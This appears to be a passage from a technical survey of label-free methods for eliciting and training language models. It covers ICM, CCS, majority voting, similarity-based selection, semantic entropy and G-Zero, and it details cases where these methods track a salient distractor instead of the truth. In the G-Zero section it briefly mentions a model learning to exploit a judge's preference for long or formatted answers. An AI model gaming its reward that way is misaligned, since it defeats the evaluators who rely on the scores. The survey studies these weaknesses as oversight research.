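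The results for the reward models themselves are less favorable. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the unsupervised Sonnet model averaged 79%, lower than the one trained with 5,000 human labels. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the unsupervised version scored slightly higher. Wen and colleagues had earlier announced that an assistant based on Haiku also outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. The advantage over human labels disappeared with the stronger model, perhaps because a stronger model learns more from good labels.

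A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus judged the assistants. It comes from the same company as Sonnet and probably shares much of Sonnet's pretraining data. If both models favor a certain tone, the unsupervised reward model could train its assistant to use that tone, and the judge could then reward it. The judge probably also learned from human labels similar to those behind the other assistant, which would favor that assistant instead. Human ratings would show how much either effect matters.

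### Salience and the poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and made sure that only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem counted as the better one. The labeling model had to judge which poem was better without any hint of this preference. ICM did no better than random guessing.

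The task is formally easy because every pair has one correct answer, which a program can check by searching for the word "sun". Labels that followed this rule would probably also score well on mutual predictability, since a model that saw a hundred of them in its prompt could pick up the pattern. But the search has to find those labels by following the model's own guesses, which depend on what the model already associates with good poetry, so nothing steers it towards labels based on the word "sun".

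The missing factor is salience, which is how readily a model uses a concept to sort examples without being told which concept is meant. Correctness is salient for solutions to word problems, and helpfulness is salient for replies to a user, but one person's preference for poems that mention the sun is not. The theory of Qiu and colleagues is consistent with this, because it favors a prior close to the process that produced the true labels, and a pretrained model assigns very little probability to a reader who judges poems by one word.

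The poems show what happens when the intended concept has too little salience. A different concept can also have too much.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, made this objection before ICM existed. Their target was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite probabilities. They proved that this requirement fits any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let $h$ be such a feature, with value 0 or 1 for each question, and let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The loss is then

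$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The feature could be whether the question has an even number of letters. The proof shows that a perfect score is compatible with any feature, although a linear probe may be unable to express some features and training may never find them. The feature the probe learns depends on what stands out in the model's hidden states.

To test which differences label-free methods pick up, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then tried to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabeled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, sorted the reviews by the added word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values.

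In a second, more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked an opinion, since checking whether the same word appears twice would give the same results.

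In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying other texts by topic but did not give her view of the text in question. Her classifications were correct except for companies, which she misclassified because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies while classifying the other topics well. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, even with more consistency rules. A language model has to represent what many different people believe in order to predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

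Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses this problem. It does handle arbitrary features, because a model can't predict one coin toss from the others. But Alice's opinion is highly predictable. Suppose that, with 100 reviews in the prompt, a model assigns each label a probability of 0.99 when the labels follow Alice's opinion and 0.9 when they follow the actual reviews. Mutual predictability is then about −1 for Alice's labels and −10.5 for the correct ones, so the term meant to solve the problem gives Alice's labels the higher score.

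### A professor and a fact-checker

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the objection on a wider range of methods. In place of ICM, they ran bootstrapped prompting, which needs less compute and which Shrivastava and colleagues had earlier compared with ICM. They also tested CCS, PCA, and a probe trained with correct labels on the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

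In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to tell which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was more correct. The researchers added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" to each prompt, followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the researchers changed the punctuation of one solution at random, and less than two when they changed its tense.

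The problems still had unique answers, but this evidently gave little protection. The size of the loss seems to depend on how much the added feature stands out. However, the model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When it can't solve a problem that way, a professor's opinion would normally be good evidence, and the model couldn't know that this professor was right only half the time.

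The second test used short political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the researchers asked whether a statement was left-wing, the answers from all methods mostly matched the political labels. When they asked whether it was factually correct, the answers still matched the political labels more often than the factual ones for every method except ensembles that combined many PCA probes.

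A clear instruction can therefore fail to make the intended concept the salient one. In a similar test on comments from a news site, when the question was about sexual explicitness, most methods responded to toxicity about as much as to sexual explicitness, or more. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception. The PCA ensembles that had coped with the political statements did not help.

### Confidence about questions with no agreed answer

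Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A method gives each one a truth score, positive if it looks true and negative if it looks false. Ideally, correct solutions would score high, wrong ones low, and political claims in between. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B and measured success in two ways.

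The first measure, AUROC, covers only the arithmetic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution has a higher truth score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second measure, relative confidence, compares the scores $G$ on GSM8K with the scores $P$ on political claims:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

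where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the two average scores. The denominator is the variance of all the scores when each kind of question makes up half of the mixture. To see how the measure behaves, suppose a method gives every correct solution a score of +3 and every wrong one −3, with equal numbers of each. Its AUROC is 1, and its relative confidence depends on what it does with the political claims:

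| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% | Undecided on every political claim |
| Half +1, half −1 | 90% | Slight leanings |
| Half +3, half −3 | 50% | As confident about politics as about arithmetic |
| All +6 | 33% | Separates politics from arithmetic |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic, but neither the unsupervised methods nor those that used labels from the easier task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two averages are equal, a figure below 60% means that the political scores have more than two-thirds of the variance of the arithmetic scores. A probe trained with full labels, including a target halfway between true and false for every political claim, did much better. The model's hidden states therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of question, but the unsupervised methods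 did not use it to give political claims less confident scores.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated arithmetic from politics, as in the last row of the table. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial mixture made this mistake more likely. Bootstrapped prompting treated political claims as ordinary factual claims. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's own summary, this method labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. Each round's labels became the examples for the next, so a political leaning in the first guesses could become a consistent pattern. The final labels are perfectly coherent, and someone who saw only the scores could mistake them for knowledge.

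### What a moral label records

ICM's results on moral questions look much better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested it with four pretrained models on two benchmarks of moral judgment. On a sample from Norm Bank, which contains claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

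The second benchmark, ETHICS, has separate questions for different moral theories. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% without examples to 86% with ICM. It rose from about 58% to 80% on both duties and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. One such question compares a game of hide-and-seek in which a younger brother giggles throughout with one that tires him out enough to nap without whining.

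These percentages measure agreement with particular groups of people. Norm Bank records what crowdworkers think, and its creators do not claim that those judgments are right. The labels in ETHICS come from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The dataset keeps only examples on which enough workers agreed, such as four out of five, and leaves out ambiguous cases. Removing the questions on which people disagree leaves questions with something close to a unique answer. ICM's success shows that a pretrained model can recover a broad consensus among such workers. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but a model could also do well by knowing what most people say.

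A third test, of social bias, combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and measured how often a model failed to affirm that a group had, or should have, a right. Pretrained models failed 11.97% of the time and ICM 4.1%. But a program that labeled every statement true would never fail, and giving everything the same label is ICM's typical error when no constraint prevents it. Some of the statements are also factually doubtful. If a government denies a group the right to a defense in court, "false" is an accurate label for the claim that the group has that right.

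Where no consensus exists, maximizing coherence can produce labels that follow a different distinction from the one requested. A reader replicating ICM tried it on a set of everyday moral dilemmas and reported the result in a comment on the announcement by Wen and colleagues. According to the model's own explanation, the labels separated restraint, self-care and keeping to principles from assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. This was a single informal run, and the model's explanation may be wrong. The distinction is a plausible way to sort dilemmas, but it doesn't establish which side is right.

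Coherence should arguably carry more weight in ethics than in arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues compare their method to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for a process in which people revise their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two no longer conflict. If moral views are justified in this way, coherence is part of what makes a moral label right, whereas in arithmetic it is only evidence that a label is right. But people who start from different convictions may reach different equilibria, and philosophers still debate when they would converge. ICM starts from whatever associations a model has learned, so the model's users might not accept even a perfect equilibrium.

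One response is to choose the point of view in advance. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to generate examples that steer a model towards the values of a specified group. This assumes that the same questions have several coherent sets of labels, one for each group, and that someone outside the method decides which to look for. Only members of the group can confirm that the labels represent them.

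### A condition the score cannot check

ICM failed on the poems even though they had unique answers, and did fairly well on Alpaca's preferences, which strictly speaking had none. Coherence methods therefore depend most on the intended concept also being the salient one. Mathematics usually meets this condition because correctness is the obvious way to sort solutions, but the professor's sentence was enough to disrupt it.

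The signal does not show when the condition fails. ICM's score depends on the claims, the labels and the model, and the user's intent affects it only through the wording of the prompt. If two people ran ICM on the same pairs of poems with the same prompt, one looking for good poems and the other for sunny ones, they would get the same labels and the same score. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they do serious damage, because people will most want these methods where they have no labels to test them with.

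Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to check whether the model's labels are based on the concept they intended. A small check can catch a large mismatch. If the labels follow political leaning and agree with the facts only half the time, 50 checked labels will contain about 25 errors. A smaller mismatch is harder to catch. If the labels reflect what most people believe instead of what is true, and the two differ on 5% of the questions, a perfect check of 50 labels would find two or three errors, which could pass for ordinary noise, and checkers who share the popular beliefs would find none.

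## Measuring agreement between open-ended outputs

ICM labels claims about open-ended responses as true or false, which avoids comparing the responses themselves. A more direct approach compares them using a similarity measure instead of exact match, then selects the response most similar to the others.

This rule is much older than language models. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) traces it to work by Bickel and Doksum from 1977, under the name minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Given $N$ sampled outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a similarity measure $u$, it returns

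$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j)$$

The risk is the expected loss from choosing an output that differs from the right one. Nobody knows the right one, so the other samples stand in for it.

Majority voting is the special case in which $u$ is 1 for two equal final answers and 0 otherwise. For each rollout, the sum then counts the rollouts with the same answer, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows. If five rollouts on 17 × 24 end in 408, 408, 408, 398 and 388, each 408 has an average similarity of 3/5 and the other two answers each have 1/5.

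Changing the measure of agreement can change which answer wins among the same samples. Suppose five rollouts date a photograph to 1920, 1920, 1931, 1932 and 1933. Under exact match, 1920 wins with 2/5. If dates within a year of each other count as equal, 1932 wins with 3/5.

### Replacements for exact match

One alternative to counting exact matches is to have the language model compare the responses. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put eight responses into a single prompt and asked the model for the most consistent one. When a question asks for a list and no two lists match, the model can still pick the list whose items appear most often in the others. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with this method and 90.4% with majority voting. On TruthfulQA, where the free-text answers rarely match exactly, the share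 of truthful answers rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7% with this method.

The method depends on how well the model can read and count. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues raised the number of responses to 16. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tried it with a 3-billion-parameter model and found no improvement in mathematics with any number of samples.

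Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compare vectors instead. They append six special tokens to each finished response and average the model's internal states at those tokens. Training changes only the six tokens, so that responses with the same answer get similar vectors and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the method picks the response with the highest

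$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

The exponential gives close matches more weight. Similarities of 1 and 0 have the same plain average as two similarities of 0.5, but the first pair scores 4.2 and the second 2.7. A response near one tight group therefore scores higher than one halfway between several groups.

With Llama 3.1 8B and ten responses per question, the method averaged 72.3% on six short-answer benchmarks, against 72.2% for an ordinary vote. On tasks with long answers it averaged 65.2%, slightly ahead of the 64.8% for Universal Self-Consistency. The six tokens were trained on mathematics and trivia questions and on explanations of multiple-choice answers, so the method applies a standard of sameness learned from questions with a unique answer even to summaries and programs.

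A general-purpose embedding model, which converts any text into a vector, can also be used to measure agreement. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) grouped the response vectors and chose the response nearest the center of the largest group. This method scored up to 17 points higher than a random pick on MATH-500 and up to 4 points higher on programming problems. On news summaries it gained about one point of ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text.

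*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared several similarity measures on the same kind of task. They sampled 30 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction from five Llama models. The table shows the average change in win rate relative to greedy decoding, with GPT-4o as the final judge.

| How the method chooses a response | Change in win rate (points) |
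|---|---|
| A judge model grades it against each of the others | +3.6 |
| Similarity of words in context (BERTScore) | +1.5 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | +1.3 |
| Similarity of embeddings | −1.4 |
| The same judge model grades it alone | +1.7 |
| It is the longest | −3.5 |

The judge model, Prometheus, was trained to grade responses, so the best result uses information from outside the model that wrote them. Prometheus also grades quality, not just similarity, using the other response as a reference. The other samples clearly helped, since its gain without them was less than half as large. But its lead over word overlap is weak evidence that similarity alone identifies good responses.

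### Five replies to one question

One of the questions in Ahmed and Elafifi's tests is "Should I buy a horse?" Suppose a model gives these five replies:

- A: It depends on your budget, your free time and your experience.
- B: Think about whether you have the money, the time and the skills.
- C: Consider the cost, the time commitment and how well you ride.
- D: Lease one for six months first, and make sure that includes the winter.
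- E: Ask what the nearest stable charges per month. Over the years, that will probably cost you more than the horse.

The first three replies say almost the same thing, which anyone asking the question probably already knows. D and E are more useful but have little in common with each other. An exact-match vote would end in a five-way tie because no two replies are worded identically. The table gives made-up similarities between the replies, and its last column gives each reply's average similarity to the other four.

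| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.43 |

The rule returns A. The calculation measures only similarity to the other answers, so giving better advice wouldn't in itself raise D's score. Even if E were an exact copy of D, their average would be 0.50, and the rule would still return A, which has 0.65.

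When reasonable people disagree on a question, the same arithmetic removes the minority view. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that a user would see no sign that the program had made a choice.

### Whether typical outputs are good

Similarity-based selection relies on typical outputs tending to be good. When correct answers match and errors differ from one another, this tendency follows from the condition under which majority voting picks the correct answer. For translations, summaries and advice, the tendency needs separate evidence.

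The most direct support comes from translation. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked sampled translations by their average similarity to the others and compared this ranking with the scores of a separate model trained to rate translations. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.10 and 0.24. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 55% to 62% of pairs in the same order. The relationship is weak, but tau stayed below 0.02 for random rankings.

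Summaries also provide some support. *ModeX* (2026), which uses overlap in wording to select the most typical output, reports that the rejected summaries often left out important keywords or contained errors. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, grading against the other samples helped most on writing tasks, though the complication about Prometheus applies to that result.

Ontalvilla and colleagues found a larger effect when they chose the response farthest from the center, which lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. But they ran this test on MATH-500, where each problem has a unique answer, so the result is weak evidence about advice.

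Agreement may not be the best criterion for choosing among summaries. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, ROUGE scores on government reports rose from 40.2 to 42.4. However, the reference summaries were about 500 words long, which may have favored detail.

Oh and Lee measured how often each method chose a response from the largest group. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B, their own method did so 94.1% of the time and Universal Self-Consistency 86.5%, yet Universal Self-Consistency produced more truthful answers (50.6% compared with 48.8%). On a set of programming problems, their method followed the majority 93.3% of the time and solved 82.3% of the problems, the same as a single response. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to other preferences built into the competing methods, which evidently sometimes helped more than a closer match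 to the majority.

Ahmed and Elafifi found that selecting from up to 64 samples gave almost no benefit on open-ended prompts, adding at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale across three small models. On 200 mathematics problems, the same procedure raised one model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%.

The samples barely differed, so this result doesn't show that typical responses are bad. All 64 replies about the horse opened with the same framing and varied only in the factors they listed. On 73 of 120 open-ended prompts, at least 95% of the samples fell into one group. The researchers' method can group replies that share a template but differ in content, so the replies may have differed more than these figures suggest.

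Replies like D and E may therefore never appear among the samples. Ahmed and Elafifi link the lack of variety to instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the typical case, the largest group contained 97% of the tuned model's samples but only 38% of the pretrained version's. Raising the temperature to 1.5 restored some variety but lowered the quality of single responses by 0.81 points, of which selection recovered only 0.17.

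These results are consistent if most unusual outputs are unusual because they contain errors. The output most similar to the others is then better than average, since it avoids omissions, mistranslations and broken sentences. But an exceptionally good response is also unlike the others, and a similarity score doesn't distinguish it from a failure. Selection by similarity should therefore help most on tasks with many ways to fail and little room to excel, such as translating a weather report, and least on advice and fiction.

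### Training on similarity

Jiang and colleagues use similarity as a training signal, as TTRL uses the majority vote. For each input, the model writes 64 responses and a small embedding model converts them into vectors. A clustering program keeps only the largest group, to remove failed responses. Within that group, the response with the highest average similarity becomes the preferred response and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

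With the five replies about the horse, this procedure would probably keep A, B and C and train the model to prefer A to C, even though both give the same advice. Without the clustering step, it would train the model to prefer A to D.

The table compares similarity with two other label-free signals. One gives higher scores to responses with low entropy, and the other has the model grade its own responses from 1 to 5. The German-to-English translation scores use BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference text, and the news summary scores use a version of ROUGE.

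| Model and task | Before training | Similarity | Low entropy | Own grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation | 16.4 | 20.2 | 7.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 16.4 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, translation | 6.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 7.2 | 9.2 | 20.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, translation | 20.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries | 20.7 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 0.1 |

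Only the similarity signal never lowered a score in these six cases. Each of the other signals sometimes destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Similarity produced small gains on Llama-3-8B, which started with the highest scores. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to finish in the required format. Jiang and colleagues had to allow Qwen2.5-7B longer responses because the program couldn't read answers that the length limit had cut off.

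A control experiment suggests that the signal is real. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in every pair and trained again, and in nearly all cases the models ended up worse than before training. If any training on the model's own responses were enough to improve it, as with random rewards on Qwen, the swapped pairs should have helped too.

Training also made the responses more alike. For Qwen2.5-7B, the spread of the response vectors shrank by about 20% on German translation and 11% on news summaries, while the variety of words hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter in practice, since few developers repeat such training over many rounds, and suggest raising the temperature when variety is important. In Ahmed and Elafifi's tests, raising the temperature lowered quality by more than selection could recover.

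### Grouping responses by meaning

Grouping can also measure how uncertain a model is. Ahmed and Elafifi trace their own grouping step to this use, including semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and others published in 2024 to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Ordinary entropy treats "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different outputs. Semantic entropy first groups responses with the same meaning and then computes

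$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of the probability in group $c$. Suppose five replies name Australia's capital, three of them with different wordings for Canberra, one with Sydney and one with Melbourne. The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and $H$ is 0.95. If all five said Canberra, it would be 0.

Semantic entropy doesn't require choosing a majority answer, but reading it as a sign of error assumes that correct responses share a meaning. The five replies about the horse also form groups of three, one and one, so their semantic entropy is 0.95 too. This value is a warning that some replies about the capital are false, but for the horse it only reflects that there is more than one sensible thing to say. Conversely, if 63 of 64 replies give the same commonplace advice, the entropy is about 0.08, even if the advice is unhelpful.

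Oh and Lee tested a related signal, the similarity score of the chosen response, as a measure of confidence. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.05 on trivia questions and 0.14 on MATH, but 0.17 on programming problems and 0.22 on TruthfulQA's free-text answers. Agreement was thus a less reliable guide on the two tasks with long answers, although this experiment did not test semantic entropy itself.

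### Asking for a verdict

Another way to handle open-ended responses is to show a judge one response at a time and ask, "Is this response correct?" A task may have thousands of acceptable responses, but each response then has a single correct verdict, and a program can easily compare verdicts. ICM relies on this step when it labels solutions true or false.

Asking for verdicts restores a single correct answer, but a verdict has only two options, so wrong verdicts can't scatter across many different answers. Twenty bad translations may each contain a different mistake, yet a judge that overlooks mistakes in fluent text will give all twenty the same wrong verdict.

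The judge's preferences also become part of the reward. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's ability limits how far a model can improve, and that the model may learn to exploit the judge's taste for long answers or certain formatting. The failure was severe in the results with self-assigned grades, where Llama-3-8B's summaries had almost no words in common with the references after training.

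A judge model can rank responses well and still be poor at deciding which to accept. Two people rated 100 open-ended responses for Ahmed and Elafifi, and their rankings agreed with the judge model's about as closely as with each other. But the judge's grades were about 1.6 points higher on the ten-point scale, so with a pass mark of 7, it would accept many responses that the people would reject.

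For advice, the question put to the judge also has to define what counts as correct. A lenient judge might accept all five replies about the horse because none is false, and the verdicts would then give no reason to prefer D to A. Asking "Is this the most useful thing to say?" would separate them, but people could disagree about the answer.

### Programs and proofs

Some tasks have many correct outputs, but an output can be checked without comparing it to others or asking a judge. Programs are the most familiar example, although agreement can be useful there too. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method that runs all the sampled programs on the same inputs, groups those with identical results, and picks one from the largest group. Two programs with completely different code can therefore count as the same answer. On a benchmark of database queries, this vote raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy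 from 42.4% to 45.6%. Universal Self-Consistency reached 45.5% without running the queries.

Voting on results relies on correct programs producing the same output. They do when the task is to sort a list, but when it is to find any route through a maze, two correct programs can return different routes and split the vote.

A test with a known correct result can reject a wrong answer even when most programs agree on it. Suppose a model writes ten programs to sort a list, and seven of them wrongly drop repeated numbers. On the input 3, 1, 2, all ten return 1, 2, 3, so that input doesn't reveal the mistake. On the input 2, 1, 2, the seven return 1, 2 and the other three return 1, 2, 2. A majority vote on these results chooses a faulty program. A test that expects 1, 2, 2 rejects all seven faulty programs and accepts the three correct ones, however differently they are written.

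A test can also check a property instead of an exact result, as counting neighbors does for graphs. For the sorting task, a program can verify that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. For the maze, it can check that the route is open and leads to the exit. But someone has to write the tests, and a test with the wrong expected result rewards incorrect programs. If the model writes its own tests, they are pseudo-labels and can repeat its mistakes about what the task requires.

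Lean plays the same role for proofs, since it checks each one without comparing it with the others. A single valid proof is enough even if a thousand other attempts fail, whereas majority voting works only if the correct attempts outnumber every group of matching failures.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. A computer can check these proofs far faster than experts can read the papers. The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a sign error. A Lean proof rules out such an error in the formal argument, but not in the accompanying text or in the translation of the problem into Lean.

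A valid Lean proof can still address the wrong problem. To help detect this, several models could each write a formal statement of the same problem, and Lean could check proofs that the statements are equivalent. This would be a much stricter test of agreement than any similarity score, but the statements would still match if every model misread the problem in the same way.

### Training on the effect of a hint

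G-Zero, the method by Huang and colleagues, tries to train on open-ended tasks without comparing samples or asking for verdicts. It uses two models. A proposer writes a request $q$ and a hint $h$, and a generator answers the request once without the hint and once with it. The method then measures how much less probable the hint makes the unassisted response, whose tokens are $a_1, \dots, a_T$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

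For the request about the horse, the hint might be "Suggest a cheap way to find out". If the generator had answered with reply A, adding this hint to the prompt would make the reply's words less probable, and $\delta$ would be positive. If the hint were "Mention the budget", their probability would barely change.

Training alternates between the two models. The proposer is rewarded for a large $\delta$ and penalized for long hints and repetitive requests, so it learns to find requests where a hint changes the generator's answer. The generator then trains with DPO, without seeing the hint, to prefer the response it wrote with the hint. Huang and colleagues keep only the pairs in the lower half of $\delta$ for this step, because very large shifts can make training unstable or come from hints that give away the answer.

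G-Zero doesn't need a unique answer or a test of whether two answers are the same. It relies instead on hints that improve responses, but $\delta$ measures only how much a hint changes a response. An unhelpful hint such as "Recommend the most expensive breed" would also make reply A less probable. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but it is useful only if the hinted response is nearly always the better one in the remaining pairs.

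The table compares two rounds of G-Zero with R-Zero, an earlier method that also has a model write its own problems but labels them by majority vote. IFEval tests whether responses follow exact instructions, and its column gives the strictest score for whole prompts.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval (%) | IFEval (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 8.9 | 43.1 | 10.4 |
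| | R-Zero | 8.0 | 37.6 | 14.9 |
| | G-Zero | 8.5 | 43.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 24.1 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| | R-Zero | 21.7 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| | G-Zero | 27.9 | 59.5 | 6.8 |

Majority-vote training lowered the chat and instruction scores of both models, even though it improved Qwen's mathematics. G-Zero mostly avoided these losses, but it clearly improved open-ended chat only for Llama, and only in the second round. After the first round, Llama's AlpacaEval score was slightly lower than before training.

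Qwen's results are harder to reconcile with the method's aim. In the first round, about 30% of its training pairs concerned advice and fewer than 10% concerned mathematics, yet its mathematics scores improved while its chat score barely changed. Huang and colleagues believe the model learned a more careful structure from open-ended tasks and applied it to mathematics. A pretrained model could also gain by learning to complete its answers, as in the TTRL experiments.

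The chat scores come from a judge, a much larger Qwen model that compares each response with one by GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers who train without a judge still need one to tell whether the advice got better. Reversing the pairs, as Jiang and colleagues did, would help show whether the hints carry useful information or whether any preference training would have had a similar effect.
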